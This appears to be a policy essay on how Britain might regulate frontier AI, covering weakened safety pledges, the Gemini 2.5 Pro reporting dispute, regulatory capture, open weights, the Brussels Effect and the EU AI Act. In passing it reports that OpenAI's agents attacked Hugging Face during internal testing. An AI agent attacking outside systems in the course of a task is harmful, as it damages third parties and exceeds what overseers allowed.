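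Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, so a less worried panel might give higher grades. But the grades matter less than the fact that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, which anyone can check in the companies' own documents. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do.

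Those promises were the core of what the companies had agreed to in Seoul. The commitments allow revisions if a company explains them, but Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their frameworks without clear justification.

The small number of firms probably contributed to this retreat. A company can make its safety policy depend on what each competitor does if it has four of them, but not if it has a thousand. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to those of its competitors. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that such terms let any developer apply its rules loosely as long as others do. Having few firms means that an agreement needs few signatures to cover the frontier, but also that a single company with lax rules can give all the others an excuse to relax theirs.

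Law from outside Britain may hold the companies to their frameworks better than the summit did. California can penalise a large developer under SB 53 for violating its own framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give theirs to the AI Office.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

A release from Google DeepMind, the one leading laboratory based in Britain, tested the Seoul commitments in 2025. On 25 March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat its rivals by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks, but it published nothing about safety tests. Within days, according to TIME, it had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

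On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no safety report because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model went into full production. Six days later Fortune (2025) reported that the omission also appeared to break a promise Google made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models. Google did not answer the magazine's questions about whether AISI had tested the model.

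Google published a model card, the document in which developers usually describe safety tests, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. TIME counted eight pages and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted six, but both reported that it contained little about safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with specific results. In it, Google concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google published a longer report in late June.

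On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, who called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

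A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was honouring the Seoul commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". The company also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. But it told TIME that it had given the model to AISI only after the release on 25 March, so AISI's findings could not have affected the decision to release it.

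Google's best defense is the wording of the commitments, which set no date for publishing results and call for outside evaluations only where appropriate. Google also says it tested the model itself before release. Its claim that the release was experimental is much weaker, because a company can't avoid reporting on a model by calling it an experiment and then give it to hundreds of millions of people. Google also took five months to say whether a government had tested the model. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes a similar distinction, accusing Google of breaking the spirit of its promise on risk assessment and explicitly breaking its promise to explain the role of outsiders.

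Britain had no legal power to act, because no statute obliged Google to publish a model card or give AISI the model. In June an MP asked the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, whether he would discuss the matter with Google. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in continuing discussions with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She mentioned no penalty and welcomed a framework that Google had recently published. Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests.

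Other companies had behaved similarly. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late and issued none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. By late August xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby. DeepMind's presence in Britain thus made it easier for British politicians to embarrass Google.

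Google may have changed its practice afterwards. A parliamentary question in January 2026 noted that DeepMind had given AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Kanishka Narayan's reply that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities. There may be good reasons for that secrecy, but the government is withholding information that companies had promised in Seoul to make public.

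### When officials side with the industry

A government may fail to act against a company because it lacks the legal power, or because of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture was the usual result of regulation, because a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. If he was right, frontier AI is close to a worst case for capture because so few firms build it.

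An industry can capture its regulators without bribing them. Officials may come to share its outlook because they depend on it for information, future jobs or national prestige. Close contact between officials and companies doesn't prove capture, since officials have to talk to an industry to regulate it. The evidence has to show that the contact shifted a decision in the industry's favour and left the public worse off.

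#### France and Mistral

In 2023 the French government sided with Mistral during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded the company in Paris that April, and it quickly became France's best hope of having its own frontier developer. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that these developers instead follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first.

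Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and he argued publicly against strict rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products that use AI rather than the underlying models. In February 2024, shortly after the member states approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Several members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard for months that lighter rules would protect a European alternative to American companies.

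France had a reasonable case against strict rules. If they had prevented European companies from building frontier models, Europeans would have had to buy them from America, and EU officials would have had even less influence over how companies made them. Compliance is also harder for a start-up than for Google. Germany had its own developer to protect, Aleph Alpha, but Italy reached the same view without a comparable company.

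France also lost most of the argument. The final Act imposes binding duties on all general-purpose models and stricter ones on those that pose systemic risk. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign.

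Hosting a laboratory gives a country more to regulate but can also make its government less willing to do so. The other EU governments and the European Parliament could outvote or outlast France, much as other regulators overruled Ireland on WhatsApp. If a British government became equally protective of DeepMind, it would have no partners that could overrule it.

#### Boeing and the American aviation regulator

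The large airliner industry is even more concentrated than frontier AI, since Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the planes. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its safety work. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose and paid the engineers who approved much of its design work on the FAA's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without properly informing the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn, and airline pilots' manuals did not mention it. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crash killed all 189 people on board. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet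 could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it still saw no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did.

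The FAA's defenders say delegation was unavoidable. Its acting head told the Senate that without delegation the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. An official expert committee concluded in 2020 that the system was sound and should be improved rather than abolished. The FAA also said it had waited for evidence linking the two crashes before grounding the plane, and that new satellite data provided this evidence on 13 March. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, which makes the FAA partly a victim.

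The FAA was easier to deceive because it had handed so much of the work to the company. AISI employs its own testers, but like the FAA it relies on companies to tell it what they have changed.

The foreign regulators may have had mixed motives, since China was in a trade dispute with the United States and the EU is home to Airbus. But their actions show that a country can act before the one that hosts the manufacturer. They had legal control over their own airspace and could ground an aircraft with a single order, whereas British ministers have no equivalent order for an AI model.

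#### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Clifford was probably the most influential AI adviser to recent British governments. He helped to organise the Bletchley summit and build the taskforce that became AISI, and he wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science.

In early September 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America, and said he would stay on as ARIA's chair. ARIA buys Anthropic's technology under a commercial licence, so he would have chaired one of his employer's customers. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to Narayan of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She also asked Narayan whether voluntary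 commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, five days after news of his appointment. He said he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). At Reynolds's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, so the overlap continued for two months with safeguards in place.

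Reynolds's department had approved the original arrangement. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, an ARIA spokesperson said that the department had formally reviewed it and that Clifford would withdraw from any business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic said he took no part in ARIA's commercial talks with the company and could not see them. The government had relied on similar safeguards when Clifford led the review behind the action plan. According to a UK government freedom of information release, officials had agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations" for his outside interests but kept no total of the conflicts they had identified.

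Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, and ARIA funds research rather than regulating anyone. Such moves can also be defended on practical grounds, because few people understand both frontier AI and government, and a state that barred them from later working in the industry would find it harder to recruit them.

The case is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because nobody has identified a decision that favoured Anthropic. It is better evidence that the pool of experts is small. Sunak has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, works for OpenAI. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. For example, an Anthropic executive who knows how ministers would respond to a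 threat of withdrawal would be valuable to the company even if he never disclosed anything confidential.

In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked Reynolds to publish the department's assessments and to say whether it would review its rules on such moves. The arrangement ended less than a week after MPs objected, which suggests that parliamentary scrutiny can work where a department's own checks did not.

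### Open-weight models

A rule that binds half a dozen developers works only while those developers control their models. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or see what people do with it. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of stronger safeguards for these irreversible releases as a gap in British law.

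If the three-month gap that Raschka measured between closed and open-weight models holds, an ability that only a few companies can offer in September will be available by December to anyone with enough hardware. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to dangerous abilities, so the real delay could be longer or shorter.

Few companies can train the strongest open-weight models, and a government with jurisdiction over them could still impose conditions before release. This is harder for Britain because several of these companies are Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the safety commitments made in Seoul, and Moonshot was not among the twenty signatories that METR counted in 2025. Running the largest models takes expensive servers, which most businesses rent from cloud companies. A government could require those companies to check what they host, and five of them own most of the world's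 AI chips. That would cover ordinary commercial use but miss a criminal group or hostile state with its own servers.

Mistral objects to treating open weights mainly as a danger. It told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises open models even though customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk. Mistral has a point, because independent researchers can examine its models far more closely than they can examine Gemini, and without the developer's permission. But the controls that one customer adds don't stop another from removing them. Open weights also don't explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, since Nvidia releases open-weight models too and has published its framework.

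Open-weight models put a time limit on what a regulator can achieve through the leading firms. If British testers find that a new closed model can break into hospital computer systems, its developer can restrict who uses it. The hospitals may then have about three months to fix their systems before an open model can break into them too.

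## Whether access to the national market can carry rules abroad

A government can forbid a developer to sell anything in the country until it meets certain conditions, wherever its laboratory is and whoever owns it. British hospitals that have three months to fix their systems are potential customers of the firms whose models endanger them, as are British banks, software companies and government departments. A firm faced with such conditions may change its product everywhere, as Apple did with the iPhone's charging socket, but it may also make a special version for one country or stop selling there.

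Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the first of these outcomes the Brussels Effect in 2012. She wanted to know why companies so often follow EU rules on chemicals, food and privacy in countries that never adopted them. She argued that a government can set rules for the world through its market if five conditions all hold.

### Bradford's five conditions

The first condition is market size. A firm must lose more by leaving the market than by obeying its rules.

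The second is regulatory capacity, which means that officials have the expertise to write workable rules and the legal power to punish firms that break them. A large market without such officials has little influence, because firms can ignore its rules and keep selling.

The rules must also be strict. A firm that meets the strictest rule it faces usually meets the laxer ones too, so the strictest government sets the standard.

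Fourth, the rule must target something that cannot move to another jurisdiction. If a country taxes share trading, traders can move to another financial centre, but a rule on products sold to Europeans applies wherever the products are made, because the customers stay in Europe.

The last condition is that firms cannot easily make different versions of the product for different countries, either for technical reasons or because a second production line would cost too much.

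Bradford also explained how worldwide compliance with a rule can lead other governments to copy it. An exporter that already meets an EU rule everywhere has a reason to lobby its own government for the same rule, so that rivals who sell only at home must bear the same cost.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, were among the first to apply this theory to AI. They studied the EU's proposed AI Act and tentatively concluded that parts of it would probably spread through both firms' own choices and other countries' laws. They thought worldwide compliance was most likely among large American technology companies with systems the Act classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Alex Engler predicted a smaller effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He thought the Act would change AI in internationally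 traded goods and on global platforms, but that firms would separately adapt software made for one customer or country.

Both studies came out before ChatGPT and before the Act's final rules for general-purpose models. The EU and Britain compare as follows on frontier models.

| Condition | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Strong: about 450 million people | Moderate: about 69 million people and roughly a fifth of the EU's output |
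| Regulatory capacity | Mixed: wide legal powers, less technical expertise | Mixed: expert testers, no statutory powers over models |
| Strict rules | Strong: binding duties on developers | Absent: no frontier AI law |
| Target cannot flee | Strong for paid services, weak for open weights | The same |
| Product cannot be split | Depends on the rule | The same |

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the EU's cyber security agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. It recommends that the EU's AI Office learn to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on what developers report.

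Access to a national market gives a country leverage over a developer that sells a paid service there, because the developer can't take its customers elsewhere. That leverage is weaker when people can download the model itself. Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of opening an inquiry in January 2025, and authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated the company. According to CEPS, anyone could download the model's weights throughout. The AI Act requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU, but that representative has no control over copies on other people's computers.

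Whether a firm can offer different versions of a frontier model in different countries depends on which part of the model the rule concerns. A developer trains one underlying model at enormous expense and then adds cheap layers around it, including filters, age checks and privacy settings. It can easily give British users a different filter, but giving them a different underlying model might require another training run.

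### When a firm complies, splits its product or leaves

A worked example, with illustrative figures in millions of pounds a year, shows how these conditions interact. Let R be the profit a firm earns in a country before it pays for the new rule, and c the basic cost of complying there (staff, tests and paperwork). Making a separate version for that country costs a further k. Applying the rule worldwide instead costs a further s, including any sales lost elsewhere.

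The firm earns 0 if it leaves the country, R − c − k if it makes a local version, and R − c − s if it complies worldwide. It picks the option that earns the most. In every case below, c is 20.

| Case | R | k | s | Local version | Worldwide compliance | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on content | 300 | 10 | 50 | 270 | 230 | Local version |
| Rule on the underlying model | 300 | 500 | 50 | −220 | 230 | Worldwide compliance |
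| Costlier rule on the underlying model | 300 | 500 | 400 | −220 | −120 | Leave |
| The same costlier rule from a coalition | 2,000 | 500 | 400 | 1,480 | 1,580 | Worldwide compliance |

A content rule might require the model to refuse certain questions about elections. The developer could comply with a filter for British users, and users abroad would see no change. A rule on training data might require the developer to remove material on dangerous viruses. A separate model for Britain would then cost more than the whole British market is worth, so the firm would do better to make the change for everyone.

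R appears in both formulas for staying, so it doesn't affect the firm's choice between a local version and worldwide compliance, which depends only on whether k is larger than s. Market size does affect whether the firm stays, because R has to exceed c plus the smaller of k and s. A country of Britain's size can therefore change a product worldwide if its rule is cheap to apply everywhere and expensive to apply in one country alone. In the third case, however, it would need a market worth more than 420.

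Even a strict law in a very large market can change a product only in that market. The EU's Digital Markets Act made Apple let iPhone users install rival app stores in 2024. Apple could tell by software which users were in Europe, so it allowed the stores there and kept its ban in other countries.

The example leaves out the option of launching late, which matters a great deal for AI. Suppose Britain requires a test that takes 60 days, and the firm can't start it until the model is otherwise ready. Waiting would cost the firm about 49 of the 300 it earns in Britain each year, so after compliance costs it would keep 231. If it earns 10,000 a year worldwide, delaying the launch everywhere would cost more than 1,600. The firm would therefore launch abroad on schedule and in Britain two months later. A compulsory test can thus delay the release in Britain without delaying it anywhere else, though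 if British testers found a flaw, the firm might still fix the model for everyone.

### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

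Stricter duties apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

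The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's parent company had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

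A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with industry and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are not, and a firm that stays out has to show in some other way that it complies. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these applies only to models with systemic risk, and it is far more specific than the promises that companies made in Seoul:

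- A developer must give the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale in Europe.
- It must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for evaluators and found none.
- It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious cyber security breach within five.

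Under these terms, Google could not have delayed its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would have had to send one to the AI Office at about the time of the launch, even if the public never saw it.

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose AI, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

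Enforcement under the Act is only four months old, and European investigations of technology companies are slow. Ireland took almost three years to fine WhatsApp after opening its inquiry. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply. It will probably take several years to learn how firms behave when they face a real risk of a multibillion-dollar fine.

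### Whether firms changed their practice outside the EU

Privacy law has a longer record, and a 2023 dispute between OpenAI and Italy produced almost every outcome in the worked example. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, having added an age check for Italian users, a form Europeans could use to object to its use of their data, and a switch that let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training.

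Only the switch might be an example of the Brussels Effect. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to add it, because businesses were worried about employees pasting secrets into ChatGPT. But OpenAI announced the switch three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, and the Italian authority had asked for better control over personal data, so OpenAI probably added it sooner because of Italy.

Meta took a different approach in 2024 when it released versions of its Llama models that could interpret images. The licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using them. Developers elsewhere got the models without any changes for European law.

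The AI Act's safety duties should spread more easily than privacy settings, because a developer that tests its underlying model for the AI Office has also tested the model used everywhere else. But the effect is hard to detect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their models and published safety frameworks before the EU's code of practice existed, and might have done the same without it. xAI provides better evidence, because it had published only a draft framework by early 2025 and issued a final one in August, three weeks after saying it would sign the code's safety chapter. xAI had also promised a framework in Seoul, but by August it was six months past that deadline.

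Some of the benefits of the EU's rules stay in the EU. Developers send their model reports to the AI Office confidentially, and British officials have no right to see them. If the AI Office learns that a model can help someone break into a power station, the developer may fix the model for all its customers, but British officials may never hear about the problem.

Evidence of rule copying is similarly mixed. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in placing extra duties on systems used in sensitive areas and requiring large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Canada's proposed AI law, which also took a risk-based approach, died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. The EU's act borrows its form from product safety law, and Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that countries that adopt this form could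 end up with weaker protection of fundamental rights than the EU hopes to promote.

### Which models reached Europe late

Until 2026 the debate over whether regulation limits Europeans' access to AI relied mostly on anecdotes like those about ChatGPT and Llama. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares when each became available in the United States, the EU and Britain, and uses public sources to judge why some came late or never arrived.

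| Finding | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days | None |

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release. Judging by the percentages, about 41 were in the EU and 26 in Britain, so a model held back from both seems to count twice. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. Products that handled images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text products. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of support for local languages.

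The 71-day wait was for Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of model capability when Anthropic released it in March 2024. Europeans could not use it through Anthropic's website until May, but European software developers could connect their own programs to it from the first day. People in Britain never had to wait for the highest-ranked model.

The EU and Britain have similar data protection laws, since Britain kept the EU's after Brexit. GovAI attributes the different results to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI. The same pattern occurred with Google's Bard chatbot, the forerunner of Gemini, which opened to British and American users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after the Irish regulator complained that it had received too little information. If GovAI is right about the cause, a government can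 reduce delays considerably by telling firms early what its law requires, without weakening the text.

Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public releases in either market. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had become more commercial and built up their legal teams, and because regulators had clarified the rules. It adds that American national security policy may now be a greater obstacle than European regulation, after US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

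The study has limits that matter for the British debate. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had caused any delay, but firms may act differently when they face fines. The dataset also excludes xAI and every Chinese developer. The researchers call their judgments about causes tentative, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for a delay when their product was not ready.

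A count of releases also gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model, and it does not measure how much people lost by waiting. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* begins by reporting that the rules are stalling the adoption of AI, but the researchers compared launch dates, not use. In the same article, John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, concludes more cautiously that policymakers should treat delays as one factor when they design rules.

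### Reynolds's argument about access

Laid out in steps, Reynolds's case against a British frontier AI law is roughly this:

1. Companies in the United States and China develop frontier AI, driven largely by competition between those two powers, and a British law would not slow them down.
2. If Britain placed legal duties on these companies, they might withhold their newest models from it.
3. Britain needs those models, partly to protect itself against the dangers that they create.
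4. It should therefore pursue common international rules instead of legislating alone.

The first premise is largely true, since even DeepMind's owner is American. But it only counts against a law intended to slow development. Corbett reported Reynolds as saying that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI, and few of Reynolds's critics think it could. Requiring outsiders to test a model before it goes on sale in Britain could be worthwhile even if nobody in California slowed down.

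GovAI's figures bear only on the second premise, and they support a weak version of it. Companies do hold products back because of regulation, including in Britain. Examples from other industries are closer to what Reynolds fears. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud storage to new British users, reportedly because the government had secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 after a law required it to pay publishers. Canada's economy is somewhat smaller than Britain's, and Meta evidently decided it could do without Canadian news.

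Google was subject to the same Canadian law and also threatened to remove news, but then agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. A company loses little by threatening to leave, and a government can't easily check the company's estimate of its own costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

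Britain would lose access to the frontier altogether only if all the leading developers stayed away at once. If only Anthropic left, its British customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, whose best models are not far behind. Each company would also know that leaving would give its rivals those customers. GovAI examined 375 releases over eight years and found no point at which Britain had to wait for the best model. Britain didn't require testing for any of those releases, though, so the record makes a general withdrawal look unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Companies could more easily withdraw AISI's early access, which they give voluntarily.

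Reynolds's third premise is better supported. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so conditions on a few developers could affect many industries. Even a short delay could be dangerous for security. If a new model that is good at hacking goes on sale abroad in January and in Britain in March, foreign criminals can use it against a British hospital for two months before the hospital can use it to find its own weaknesses. Britain would bear this harm, unlike the cost of a late launch in the worked example, which falls on the developer.

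A well-designed law could avoid much of that harm by letting hospitals, banks and security agencies use a model while testing continued. Developers already do something similar by choice. GovAI lists several models from early 2026 that were released only to selected organisations.

The premises support the conclusion less well than Reynolds suggests, because a country can legislate and negotiate at the same time. Business Quarter reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to keep the option of introducing protections before international talks end. Reynolds's reasoning would also apply to almost every other country. If each waits for common rules for fear of losing access, none will have a working law to offer as a model when the talks begin.

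### Byrne's reply

Byrne replies that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain even if its developers are elsewhere. Parliament regulates German cars and American medicines by deciding what people may sell in Britain, without any power over the factories. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, compared the testing she wants for AI with safety assessments in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

The comparison is legally sound. If a foreign company refuses to cooperate, Parliament can ban it from selling in Britain and fine any British subsidiary. The power that ministers proposed in October, to inspect AI firms anywhere in the world, would have to depend on sanctions like these, because British inspectors can't force entry to an office in San Francisco.

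Byrne's reply is weaker as a plan for leading other countries. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of a power to halt deployment. Such a power would remove a dangerous model from British websites, which is a good reason to have it. But the model would stay on sale in France, so the power would not make Britain a leader. To have an effect abroad, the law would need to change the underlying model or produce test results that others use.

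Conditions on sales also don't cover much of what worries the committee. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, which involved no customers. The committee also wants controls on training and internal use, but if Britain made these a condition of sale, a developer in California could comply only by letting Britain supervise its work there. That is a much larger demand than a test before sale, and a firm would be more likely to leave the British market over it.

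*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of Byrne's questions to Burnham on 30 November, bears on whether firms would leave. Byrne asked whether the laboratories would accept the government's four new principles, which include rapid reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and had picked up from some in the industry "that intervention is needed". A company that had said this in private would find it embarrassing to leave Britain over a testing law. But it may have meant international rules, which would bind its competitors everywhere, and Burnham was presenting his principles as the start of a conversation about global guardrails.

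Reynolds and Byrne could both be right, depending on how far a British law goes beyond the EU's. A developer that sells in the EU already has to evaluate its models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. If Britain imposed the same duties and accepted the same documents, compliance would cost little extra, and a firm that had stayed in the EU would have no reason to leave Britain. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has similarly relied on approvals by trusted foreign regulators to speed up its own. Byrne would get enforceable terms with little risk of firms leaving, but Britain would be following the EU's rules.

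To lead through its market, Britain would have to require something that the EU does not, such as a government test that every frontier model must pass before release. Reynolds's warning is most plausible for a rule like this, and much would depend on how long the test took. In the worked example, a 60-day wait cost the developer about 49 of its 300 in British profit. A two-week legal deadline for the testers would reduce that loss to about 12, and if they could work alongside the developer's own testers before launch, there might be no loss at all.

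## How the United States and China limit what other governments can do

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government ordered it to stop foreigners from using them. People in Britain lost access to two of the most capable AI models for almost three weeks, although Parliament had passed no law on frontier AI. Reynolds is right that Britain could lose access to the frontier, but avoiding every law that a developer might dislike would not guarantee access, because American officials have powers over American companies that no host or customer country has.

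### Powers that come with the parent company

British ministers have no power to decide which foreigners may use Google's Gemini, even though DeepMind is in London. The US government can claim that power through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Officials can control a whole class of products or write to a single company, as they did with Anthropic. The controls also apply inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a British colleague there, American law treats that as an export to Britain.

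The order to Anthropic covered its own foreign employees. If Google received a similar order, DeepMind's researchers could lose the right to use a model they had designed in London, at least if Google had trained it in the United States. Britain could do little except ask for an exemption.

A parent company's home country can also demand information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. While it was in force, if a Google model was large enough, American officials could demand information about it that AISI could only request.

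### The withdrawals of June 2026

| Date | What happened in the United States | What it meant in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models | Nothing at first, and the order does not mention allies |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreigner to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Both models disappear, but older Claude models still work |
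| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again | No change |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | The public has to wait, as it does in America |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Fable 5 returns on 1 July, and talks continue on Mythos 5 for foreign partners |
| 8 July | Trump's administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | OpenAI can open the model to British users |

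The executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, followed alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's first Mythos model. It directed the head of the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with officials. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Lobbying had reportedly cut the examination period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

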